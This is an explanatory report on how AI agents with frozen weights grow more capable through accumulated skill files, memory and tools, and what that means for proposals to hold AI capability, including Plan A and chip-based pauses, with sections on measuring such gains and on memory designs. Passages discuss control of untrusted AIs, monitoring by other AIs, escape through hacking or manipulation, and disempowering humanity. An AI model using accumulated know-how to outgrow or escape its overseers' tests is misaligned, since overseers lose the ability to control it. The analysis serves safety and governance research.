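# Capability gains from accumulated tools, memory and knowledge bases when model weights are frozen

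## Frozen models, agents and proposals to hold AI capability

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training. Once the developer stops adjusting them, the weights are frozen and the model no longer changes. Many companies now run models as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks. Agents can save working code, notes on what failed and instructions for doing a job properly, and later agents can use these files. A system built on a model may therefore gain abilities over time even though the model stays the same.

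This possibility matters for some AI safety proposals, in which governments or companies would stop the most advanced models from becoming more capable for some period and use the existing models for safety research in the meantime. Suppose that such a period begins on 1 January. A researcher asks an agent to train a small model with a deliberately hidden fault, then check whether a published detection method finds it. The agent has little more than a command line. It loses hours working out how the company's computers queue jobs, and it writes all the measurement code from scratch.

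A researcher might give an agent a job on 1 January, then give the same job on 1 July to an agent running the same model with identical weights. The July agent can also read several thousand files that other agents wrote over those six months, including an explanation of the queue, working measurement code and a long list of promising approaches that failed. It may finish sooner, and may complete jobs that the January agent could not. An inspector checking whether the hold had worked would find no change in the weights, but might find a large difference in capability by giving both systems the same exam.

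### Weights, and why developers freeze them

A language model takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, using billions of weights or more. Developers set those weights by training the model on large amounts of text. They measure how wrong each prediction is, shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeat. Later stages of training do something similar with graded tasks. After release the model normally only runs, which engineers call inference. Running it does not change the weights, even if a user spends an afternoon explaining her project to it.

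Developers could keep training a model after release, but they mostly have good reasons not to. They test a specific set of weights for safety and quality, and would have to test again if the weights changed. Millions of people use copies of the same weights, so anything the model learned from one customer might appear in its responses to another. New training can also damage old abilities, often in ways that nobody notices right away.

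Training also demands more of the hardware than inference does, and some researchers want to use that difference to halt AI development. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. In October 2026, they and more than two dozen colleagues proposed that factories stop making chips capable of training new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Existing models would keep running, but no new frontier models would appear for perhaps ten years. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group add that some of these chips could have an approved model's weights wired into the circuit itself. Even with weights fixed in hardware, agents running on such chips could still write files for other agents to read.

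### From a model to an agent

A model alone produces text and stops. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness (some call it a scaffold), which is ordinary code that runs the model in a loop. The harness first puts the instructions and the task in the model's context, the text the model takes as input. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is finished or when the harness stops it.

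The context has a limited size, and the harness normally discards it when a session ends. Anything the agent learned is lost too, unless the agent saved it in a store that outlasts the session. A store can be a folder of code, a set of documents, a memory file, or a collection of skill files, which are documents, often with code attached, on how to do one kind of task. A later agent benefits when the harness finds the relevant item and puts it into the new context, a step called retrieval. The weights work the same way as before, but on different text.

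So four layers determine what an agent can do.

- Training fixes the weights. A ban on new training runs stops change here.
- Compute at run time covers how long the model may reason before it answers, how many attempts it makes and how many copies work side by side. Spending more of it often yields better results from the same weights.
- The harness supplies the tools and decides what enters the context. Engineers improve it by hand, and agents can edit it too, since it is only code.
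- Stores hold whatever earlier agents left for later ones. Their growth through the agents' own work, while the weights stay frozen, is accumulation.

When people say that a model has or lacks some ability, they are usually describing what might be called effective capability, meaning what the model, harness and stores can do together on a stated compute budget. A hold that stops training fixes only the model, so the harness, the stores and the run-time compute can still change. Somebody has to pay for more compute or work to improve a harness, but a store can grow as a by-product of ordinary work, without anyone deciding to make the system more capable.

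### What a capability hold is for

A capability hold is a period in which developers deliberately keep the capability of frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, at or below a chosen level. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues for such periods in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith writes that safe development depends on three things: progress in making AI safe, the ability to judge how risky a given step is, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or slow development when safety requires it.

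The case for slowing down is that developers need time to learn how to make each new generation of AI safe before they build it. If they build it sooner, they may not be able to control it. AI systems can shorten the work by doing alignment research, which aims to make AI reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Carlsmith puts great weight on this because human alignment researchers are few and slow. But automated researchers also need time, so the case for slowing down still holds even if AIs do nearly all the work.

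The level of a hold therefore matters a great deal. Carlsmith's earlier essay *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to radically improve safety work but not capable enough, given the countermeasures in place, to disempower humanity. A hold is an attempt to keep AI systems in that zone. Carlsmith is unsure whether the world will get to benefit from such a zone, especially for long, and accumulation gives another reason for doubt. Like a better model, better tools, memory and knowledge bases make agents more useful for alignment research, but they may also bring agents closer to being able to disempower humanity.

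Delay also postpones the benefits of safe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), which might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. In Carlsmith's rough calculation, about 0.75% of people die each year, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Nick Bostrom, whose model Carlsmith discusses, counts only the interests of people now alive and arrives at a shorter delay of a few years at most. Both results depend on how fast the danger falls each year, which depends on how much good research the agents do. Anything that makes frozen models more productive at alignment work, including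 accumulated tools, memory and knowledge bases, therefore strengthens the case for delay.

Carlsmith doubts the common view that the race between companies or countries to build superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his illustration, the chance of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your competitor does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If the other side is racing, you have reason to race. If it is holding back, racing adds 40 points of extinction risk, which may well outweigh a better position in the world that survives. The situation then resembles a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is stable as long as each party expects it of the other. He concedes that cooperation could break down if a player doesn't believe in the danger. Presumably it could also break down if a player suspects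 that the other side's systems are quietly improving. Skill files on a private server could easily raise that suspicion, and outsiders would have difficulty checking for them.

Carlsmith expects this problem to come mainly from algorithmic progress. He cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, an outlaw project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He acknowledges that a pause would probably slow algorithmic progress and that automated research might speed it up. He guesses that a coalition that controls chips could still be reasonably confident of enforcing a capability limit for at least a few years, and he considers the early years the most valuable for research anyway. His estimate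 concerns what it takes to train a dangerous model. Accumulated tools, memory and knowledge can add capability without further training, so the estimate does not establish how long a limit on the whole system's capability would last.

### Plan A and the calls to slow down

The most detailed description of a hold in operation is a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation and expressly not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the goal as slowing things down until the world is ready.

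The scenario contains two different holds. In the first, which comes early, both countries declare their computing infrastructure and the world stops all new training runs for a while, according to an unofficial digest, *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. The stop would probably be enforced through "inference-only verification", checks that data centres are running models and not training them. Agents filling a store with skill files would pass such a check, since writing and reading files is inference.

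The second hold is the more important one. After negotiations, training resumes under a shared ceiling that both countries raise together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments stop raising the ceiling when it reaches the level of top human geniuses in the mid-2030s, and set billions of AIs to work on alignment. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and contributed some text to the scenario, gives this stage about ten years. But the scenario has the governments handing some powers to trusted AIs around 2040, which suggests closer to five.

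Nobody in the scenario assumes that these AIs are trustworthy at the start. The safety case rests on control, which means keeping them in secured data centres, having other AIs watch everything they do, and testing whether they are skilled enough at hacking or manipulation to escape. Such a test measures the system only as it is that day. If the agents spend the next three years writing better tools and notes, some of them about computer security, the result may no longer apply. Under a regime this strict, the overseers would surely repeat the test, but only if they knew that the new tools and notes could have changed what the system can do.

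The AI Futures Project also takes seriously a stricter alternative, Plan S, in which the world immediately stops making frontier AI more capable and spends several years planning the next step. Its members prefer Plan A if the international deal is likely to be unstable and somewhat better models would be safe and helpful early on. Otherwise, they lean toward Plan S. Under both plans, capability is supposed to stay fixed for a long period while a great many agents keep working.

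Some people inside the industry also support slowing down. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) so that risk prevention can keep up, a much weaker measure than holding capability at a fixed level.

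### Why months matter

Advocates of a hold often reassure the public that little would change for users. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and everyone could go on using today's chatbots, while businesses found new uses for them. She adds that people have explored only a small part of what current models could do. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, report the view that AI frozen at its present level would still transform the world on the scale of the internet over 20 years. If so, the economy would probably benefit, but frozen models would also contain a large amount of unused ability, which people and agents will draw out as they learn how.

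Whether these gains are a worry depends on whether a model that is safe at release stays safe however it is later configured, which people tend to assume without examining. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued for a blanket ban on new models but would let widely deployed ones keep running, since they probably won't threaten human control "no matter how those models are combined or configured". He asked to be told if he was missing something. A model with six months of accumulated files would be one such configuration, and nobody could have tested it before release because the files did not exist yet.

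How much a frozen model can accumulate depends on how long the hold lasts. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, which leaves little time for anything to build up. A company that slows down alone can delay only by the length of its lead over competitors. The more ambitious proposals call for much longer holds. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that their plan to move computing power away from capabilities research would gain about a year, which they think is probably too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that many years are necessary. Carlsmith thinks at least a few years are feasible, and the chip proposal aims for ten.

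As a modest hypothetical, a laboratory running 1,000 agents for three sessions a day each would complete 540,000 sessions in 180 days. If one session in a hundred left something worth keeping, the store would then hold 5,400 items. Plan A is on a much larger scale. Alexander writes of tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work, and at one useful file per researcher-year, agents would need very good retrieval to find what they needed.

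None of this shows that the later system is much more capable. Files can become outdated, contradict each other, or contain mistakes that the next agent repeats. A frozen model may also be unable to use ideas it could not have come up with itself, in which case the stored files would do little more than save time. On the other hand, people have made a great deal of progress by building on written records, though their brains have hardly changed in that time.

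The usual definitions of pacing also leave unclear whether giving an old model a new library counts as developing an AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. If adding a library counts, keeping to the hold may mean restricting files that speed up alignment research, even though that research is the reason for the hold. If it doesn't, an agreed ceiling could do little to limit capability a few years later.

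That leaves open how much accumulation adds to what a frozen model can do, whether it keeps adding, and whether such gains should count against a hold.

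## Effective capability and how to measure its growth

If an agent scores higher in July than it did in January on the same exam, its stored files are only one possible reason. Engineers may have rewritten the harness in between, or the laboratory may now let the agent reason for three times as long. To measure what the files contributed, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same.

One can write effective capability as a function, C(W, H, S, B). It gives the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes with weights W, harness H and store S, when it may spend a compute budget B on each task. The effect of accumulation is the change that comes from the store alone:

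C(W, H, July store, B) − C(W, H, January store, B)

If the system completes 40% of the tasks with its January store and 48% with its July store, accumulation has added 8 points.

The tasks used to measure growth have to stay secret from the agents as well as the same between measurements. If agents worked on them in March, their accumulated store may contain the answers, in which case a high score in July would show only that retrieval works. The compute budget has to cover searching and reading the store, since looking through thousands of files uses compute that the agent could have used on the task.

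Equal budgets matter because many changes that improve an agent also make it work longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a small change to an agent's instructions, called stop-and-report. Average scores rose in all four set-ups of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark, while results on command-line tasks were small and mixed. The changed agent also cost more to run, and the experiments could not separate better use of information from extra computation. A test of a store without equal budgets would likewise credit the files with any gains that came from longer reasoning.

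The parts of a system also interact, so their separate effects may not add up. In this invented example, engineers improve the harness while agents fill the store:

| | January store | July store |
|---|---|---|
| January harness | 40% | 48% |
| July harness | 46% | 60% |

The system has gained 20 points. The store adds 8 points under the old harness and 14 under the new one, perhaps because the new harness is better at finding the right file. An inspector who tests the July store only with the January harness would report 8 of the 20 points. Testing all four combinations of harness and store takes more runs but shows where the gain came from.

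Some parts of a harness help stronger models less. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that hand-designed structure, such as search trees or separate planning agents, often gave strong models little benefit or made them worse at machine learning engineering. The proposed explanation is that developers now train models on the habits that a harness used to impose, such as recovering from a failed step. A skill file that teaches such habits might likewise help a 2024 model a lot and a 2026 model not at all.

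### Where accumulation fits among non-model gains

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements in capability that don't come from a better base model. Much of AI governance relies on developers testing a model before release, and they worry that this works less well as more of the improvement happens afterwards. They describe three sources of gain that exist now and three that may become important. A store of tools, memory or knowledge can contribute to all six.

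| Source of gain | What Goemans and colleagues mean by it | How a store can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | More compute at run time | Saved results spare later agents the work, so the same budget goes further |
| Systems | Tools, prompts, scaffolds, narrow fine-tuning | Agents write skill files and code libraries |
| Assets | Restricted data, expertise or equipment that the developer and testers lacked | Agents record private data or the results of unpublished experiments |
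| Embodiment (future) | Connecting a model to sensors and machinery | Agents save control code and notes about particular machines |
| Continual learning (future) | A model that keeps acquiring knowledge, typically by changing its weights | Agents keep acquiring knowledge in files, with the weights unchanged |
| Diffusion (future) | Effects of many AI systems working and interacting | Thousands of agents draw on each other's notes |

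Most accumulation looks like systems gain, but systems gain also includes scaffolds that people build by hand and narrow fine-tuning. Narrow fine-tuning changes the weights, so a strict hold would presumably forbid it.

The link to inference gain is easier to overlook. Say an agent spends a week of computing in March to find settings that make a training script stable, and saves them in a short file. In July another agent reads the file in a second. The July agent has stayed within its budget, yet it benefits from a week of computing that somebody paid for in the spring. A rule that capped compute per task would miss this. (Cheaper inference, which buys more computing for the same money, is a separate source of gain.)

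Accumulation can also resemble asset gain, although Goemans and colleagues mainly have government expertise, classified data and special hardware in mind. Like those assets, six months of records from a laboratory's own failed experiments would have been unavailable to the people who tested the model before release.

One objection is that the base model still limits capability. Goemans and colleagues concede that many impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. One was Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. They reply that non-model gains let more people reach dangerous capabilities even if the most capable system gets no better. That is a good answer to concerns about misuse, but a hold is also meant to limit the most capable system, so its supporters need to know how much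 the best models gain. Goemans and colleagues call for better ways to measure this, and suggest that complex systems may gain more when the underlying model is stronger. If so, a hold at the level of human geniuses, as in Plan A, would leave more room for growth than a hold today.

### Converting a gain into training compute

Eight points on one exam would mean little to a government that had set its limit in terms of training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

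1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement, such as a tool or a prompting method.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains software progress in a similar way. On a plot of capability against training compute, better software shifts the whole curve left because the same capability takes less compute.

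Suppose that ten times as much training compute would add 10 points to the exam score, and that the store adds 8. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the store has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10^0.8, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 6.3. Carlsmith cites a rate of algorithmic progress that halves compute requirements every eight months. At that rate, a factor of 6.3 corresponds to about 21 months of progress.

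Davidson and colleagues did the same calculation for an improved way of training a model to check mathematical reasoning. A 200-fold increase in compute had added 20 points and the new method added 8, so they estimated that the method was worth a 200^(8/20)-fold increase in compute, or about eightfold. They relied on published results and ran no experiments. Most of the enhancements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

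These figures are fragile because the conversion puts the measured gain in an exponent. If tenfold compute added 5 points to the exam instead of 10, the same store would count as a 40-fold increase in compute. If it added only 2, the store would count as a 10,000-fold increase, even though the agents' scores would be the same. A huge figure may only mean that extra training does little for that test. Davidson and colleagues estimated a factor of 1,200,000 for fine-tuning combined with majority voting on a mathematics benchmark, and took this implausible figure as a sign that the straight-line assumption was wrong.

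The measured gain also depends heavily on the test. When researchers gave an existing model a way to look up stored text, the gain was about 43 on one set of text, 8 to 17 on another and almost nothing on two more. Published comparisons may also exaggerate the gain, since researchers tend to choose tests that favor their method. The larger models used for comparison are often poorly trained for their size, which makes the enhancement look better than it is.

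Accumulated knowledge creates a more basic problem. No amount of ordinary training would teach a model how one laboratory's computers queue jobs, because nobody has published that information, so step 3 has no answer. Davidson and colleagues noticed a similar problem with agents, which can do things that a bare language model cannot do at all, and suggested comparing one agent with another.

A hold would make the measurement even harder, because developers could not train the larger models needed to show how much extra compute helps. They could still experiment with small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured compute-equivalent gains directly on a model with about 165 million parameters. But the gain from an enhancement can change with model size, so a result at that scale may not apply to frontier models.

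For a hold, the rate of growth matters more than the size of any one gain. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a preliminary analysis connected with the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly enhancements add up on a given base model. It concluded that there was too little data, and it criticized its own reliance on an ill-defined "average task".

A simpler method is to report the gain from the store next to the difference between real models on the same test. *BODHI* (2026) did this with a written guide for working out precise specifications of operating system code. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4 improved results by 16.3%, and giving Sonnet 4 the guide added another 13.9%. The guide therefore helped nearly as much as a new model generation, but only on that task, since a new model generally improves other work too.

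### Why small gains in reliability matter

The size of a measured gain depends on how long the tasks are. Suppose a task is a chain of N steps, the agent completes each step with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then p^N. An agent with a 99% success rate per step has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one with a 99.5% success rate has even odds at about 138 steps.

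So a store that halves the failure rate doubles the length of task that the agent can complete 50% of the time. It could do this without adding any deep knowledge. If half of all failures come from a few local traps, such as a queue that silently drops long jobs, a short file describing them might be enough.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
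| 20 | 82% | 90% |
| 69 | 50% | 71% |
| 138 | 25% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% |

The same store adds about 9 points on 20-step tasks and 25 points on 138-step tasks, but only 7 or 8 points on 500-step tasks, because the agent nearly always fails them even with the store. An inspector who tests only one task length could easily misjudge the change, so the exam should include a wide range of lengths.

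METR, a research organization, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, counted in the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that METR's data roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

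The model also predicts that the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were only a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another analyst found that a falling failure rate fit every AI model better. With a falling rate, agents would do better on very long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, and worse on short ones.

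That correction is now in doubt too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that a curve of success against task length cannot show how the failure rate changes within a task. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail early on the hard ones, so the overall failure rate seems to fall even if it is constant within each task. Running the same task several times helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs gives some evidence against a falling rate for five frontier models in an older version of the data. In the newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that failure becomes more likely as a run goes on, but its agents were making production decisions, a different kind of work.

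An agent may also notice a mistake and fix it, which the simple chain rules out. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents fail on long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, rather than because they make more mistakes than on short tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs, in which the original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover.

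If these findings hold up, files that teach agents to check their work could help more than files that make each step slightly more reliable. By the same reasoning, a false statement in a store could be especially harmful, because the agent would have the mistake before its first step.

### Elicitation and accumulation

A store can raise the exam score by drawing out an ability the model already had or by supplying knowledge it lacked. Trying to get a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. The difference matters for a hold because tests in January could in principle have revealed an ability the model already had, but not what agents would discover in April.

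Asking a model to reason step by step is clearly elicitation because it gives the model no new facts, yet Davidson and colleagues estimated that on several benchmarks it improved performance as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would. An explanation of the laboratory's queue is clearly accumulation if agents wrote it, since it supplies a fact that the model could not have known.

Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose that after months of work and 300 failed sessions, agents write a skill file with the advice to run a small test before the full job and to compare every result with a simple baseline. A fresh agent with an empty store would probably give much the same advice if asked how to avoid wasted runs. Most of the gain is therefore elicitation, even though the file looks like accumulated knowledge, because reading it mostly prompts the model to do what it already knows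 it should do. Only the choice of these two precautions from dozens of sensible ones comes from experience.

Voyager, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, wrote small programs for actions in the game, saved them in a library, and combined them into programs for more complicated actions. This case is hard to classify because GPT-4 wrote all the code, but it makes more sense to call it accumulation than to say that the library only revealed what GPT-4 could already do. GPT-4 could find out whether a program worked only by running it in the game. The library recorded the results of those trials, which a copy of GPT-4 without it would have had to repeat.

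One way to tell whether stored files elicit an existing ability or add a new one is to give an agent with an empty store a larger compute budget. If a few more minutes of reasoning let it match the agent with the full store, the files were mainly eliciting an existing ability. If it would need weeks of experiments, they were adding a new one. Many cases will fall in between, and the answer depends on how much extra compute the test allows.

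A harness may do more than reveal what is already in the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train a model to imitate a system made of a same-sized model and a harness. On puzzles and on a formal language of nested brackets, the trained model could not match the system, even with more data or longer training, possibly because the harness adds capacity that a model of that size cannot contain. On modular arithmetic, however, a model trained to reason at greater length matched and eventually beat a shorter-reasoning model with a search procedure around it. Whether a harness adds something new may depend on the task and on how long the model can reason.

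Comparing which models benefit most also doesn't settle whether a guide supplies missing knowledge or elicits abilities the model already has. In the *BODHI* experiments, mid-tier models gained more from the guide than the strongest ones, and *BODHI* suggests this is because the mid-tier models knew less about the subject. But strong models may also need less elicitation because their training already taught them good working habits, which would produce the same pattern.

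### Why nobody knows the upper limit

A test shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it says how the testers elicited those capabilities. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that a developer's evaluation gives only a lower bound on capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which also treats any one-time test as a lower bound because tools and elicitation methods keep improving.

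An average success rate also doesn't show the most a system can do on its best attempt, which matters for a hold too. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends looking for that maximum with a few long, realistic tasks, where people can step in if a website blocks the agent or a server breaks. These tests are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, so they measure reliability less well.

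The AI governance researcher Aaron Scher argues that nobody can establish an upper limit on what today's models could do with years of effort. His example is the claim that the best current AIs could automate 95% of today's AI research and development tasks, given a strong team, four years and a tenth of the compute used to pretrain those AIs. He sees no way to disprove this claim, though he thinks most people worried about AI risk would call it false.

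Scher thinks researchers haven't tried hard enough to find out what current models can do, because they have had better things to do. Companies replace their models within months, so few people spend years learning to use any one of them. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years. Scher thinks the last models researchers fully explored were the BERT family, released in 2018, which thousands of people studied for years. He finds it plausible that a few years of work and thousands of independent efforts could enable current AIs to automate almost all of current AI research without new pretraining.

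Scher's version of elicitation goes beyond accumulation to include fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and methods nobody has invented yet. A hold with frozen weights would rule out fine-tuning, so his argument cannot show how far stored files alone could go. But the argument does suggest that people might start looking for unused ability during a pause, because they would have no newer model to move on to.

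One respondent to Scher compared AI with computer chips, where engineers turned to multi-core designs only after an easier way of making chips faster had stopped working. AI researchers may likewise be ignoring many good options because training bigger models yields larger gains. This respondent concluded that a pause would be hard to enforce, since a government would have to block every path. Another respondent objected that chips kept improving only because companies kept spending more, so a government that cut funding and computing power might still stop most progress. The first answered that progress would slow down if spending stayed constant, but could still be fast.

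A third reply objected that "automate 95% of tasks" is vague and may already be true on some readings. The respondent thought that if it means nearly full automation of AI research, researchers could get a fairly good idea of the answer by extrapolating trends and making a serious effort to test it. That seems right, but the trends mostly come from successive models, each used for only a short time, so they aren't direct evidence of what happens when people work with one model for four years.

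A better experiment would use an old model. Someone in a similar discussion proposed asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with as much elicitation as possible. A laboratory could try this now by giving agents built on an 18-month-old model a good harness and several months to fill a store, then comparing them with a new model that has neither. The old model must not have been updated since its release, and its store should contain nothing written by newer models.

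Such experiments could support forecasts but not guarantees. A contributor to the discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* thinks researchers cannot prove what a model will never do under future elicitation methods, but may be able to predict a range of likely capabilities. Developers could then act if the upper end of that range, such as the 95% bound, crossed an agreed threshold. During a hold, an inspector could publish such a range on 1 January for the whole system, including files the agents have not yet written, and check on 1 July whether the exam score had stayed within it.

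## How agents store and reuse what they learn

To predict how much a store will add to a frozen model, one has to know how agents write lessons and how later agents find them. Designs vary, but most follow roughly the same cycle:

1. An agent works on a task.
2. It gets feedback, such as a failed test or a correction from a person.
3. It writes down a lesson that might help with later tasks.
4. The system checks the lesson and merges it with any similar one in the store.
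5. When a related task comes up, the harness or the agent retrieves the lesson.
6. The agent that used the lesson confirms it, corrects it or leaves it alone.

### One lesson from start to finish

GitHub (2026) gives an example in which one of its Copilot coding agents reviews a change proposed by an experienced developer. The agent notices that the developer updated a version number in the client code, the server code and the documentation. Nobody states a rule, so the developer's own work serves as the feedback. The agent uses a storage tool to save a short record with the subject, the fact that the three numbers must match, the file and line where each one appears, and the reason, that mismatched versions can cause subtle bugs.

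GitHub considered running a separate service to merge duplicate lessons and remove outdated ones, but judged it too complex and expensive at its scale. Instead, Copilot's agents check a lesson when they are about to use it. For example, when another agent is asked to raise the version number in the client code, the harness puts the project's most recent lessons into its context. The agent then opens the three lines cited in the relevant lesson, which takes a few quick file reads. Without the lesson, it would have had no reason to look at the other two files.

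If someone has since moved the documentation, the citation fails and the harness prompts the agent to save a corrected lesson. If the citations are still correct and the lesson was useful, the agent saves it again with a new date. The harness loads the most recent lessons, so it keeps loading useful ones and presumably stops loading unused ones.

Agents can check a stored lesson against its source only if the lesson cites something they can look up. When GitHub planted false lessons with bad citations, its agents caught and corrected them in every test case. But an agent can't check a lesson such as "this detection method rarely works on small models" by reading a line of code, and testing it could mean repeating weeks of experiments.

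### Kinds of store

*When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) examined how agents on the platform OpenClaw organize their memory, drawing partly on posts in which agents compared set-ups. Many had ended up with the same kinds of files: a curated long-term memory, daily logs, notes on particular tools, and shareable skill files. Common default settings may partly explain this, but research systems use similar memory stores.

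The simplest form of memory is a record of past episodes, showing what the agent saw, what it did and what happened, so the next agent doesn't have to repeat the same exploration. Long records are hard to search, though, and summaries drop details that may matter later. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full record and adds an index. While an agent plays Minecraft, the harness saves its observations and actions, along with short index entries giving the time, place and a description of each event. To return to a cave, the agent searches the index, then opens the original picture to check that it has found the right cave.

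A natural-language rule keeps only the conclusion, often in a single sentence. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes Spark, a memory system that stores each rule with a title and a question a future agent might ask mid-task. Search relies mainly on that question, so an agent can find the rule without knowing its wording. Rules spare later agents from trying approaches that others have already rejected.

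Skill files are longer and cover a whole job. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each skill as a folder with a main document explaining the method, plus helper scripts and prompts. The harness loads the skill that best matches the task, so the agent doesn't have to plan the job or write the scripts itself.

Executable code libraries store programs that agents can call directly. Voyager, the Minecraft system from 2023, is the best-known early example. It retrieved programs by comparing the current task with stored descriptions, so later attempts could reuse a working program instead of writing and debugging it again. Tablan and colleagues list several successors that save other things. ExpeL extracts lessons from a training phase, and Agent Workflow Memory saves routines from successful runs. ReasoningBank also draws lessons from failures, using a language model to judge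 which runs failed. More recent projects, such as Trace2Skill and SkillOpt, focus on improving skill documents.

Documentation and repository instructions are stored with the project, and human developers read them too. The harness often loads them when a session starts, so agents can find them easily. Tablan, Taylor and colleagues (2025) note in *Smarter Together* that Anthropic's Claude can use plain text files written for an organization, a team, a user or a project. With such files, an agent doesn't have to work out local conventions from the code, but the files take up context even when a task doesn't need them. They can also hold the memory of a whole team of agents. Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* describes Squad, a set of coding agents whose designers keep the memory in Git, the version control system, and treat the agents as disposable.

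### Memento-Skills: rewriting skills after failures

Memento-Skills leaves the language model frozen (the experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash) and changes the skills that the model reads. A formula shows how this can change the agent's behavior. The chance that the agent takes action a in situation s, given a skill store M, is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c), summed over all skills c in M

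Here μ is the chance that the router, which selects skills, picks skill c. The other factor, p, is the chance that the frozen model takes action a after reading that skill.

Suppose the router picks a good skill 90% of the time and a poor one 10%, and the model succeeds on 80% of attempts with the good skill and 20% with the poor one. The overall success rate is 74%. If the system rewrites the good skill and raises its success rate to 90%, the overall rate rises to 83% with no change to the model's weights.

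Each task goes through five steps:

1. **Observe.** The agent receives the task, together with general tips from earlier failures.
2. **Read.** The router selects a skill. If nothing suitable exists, the system can write a new skill on the spot.
3. **Act.** The frozen model carries out the task by following the skill.
4. **Feedback.** A judge, which is another call to a language model, compares the result with a reference answer.
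5. **Write.** The system updates the skill's success rate. After a success it moves on to the next task, and after a failure it tries to repair the store.

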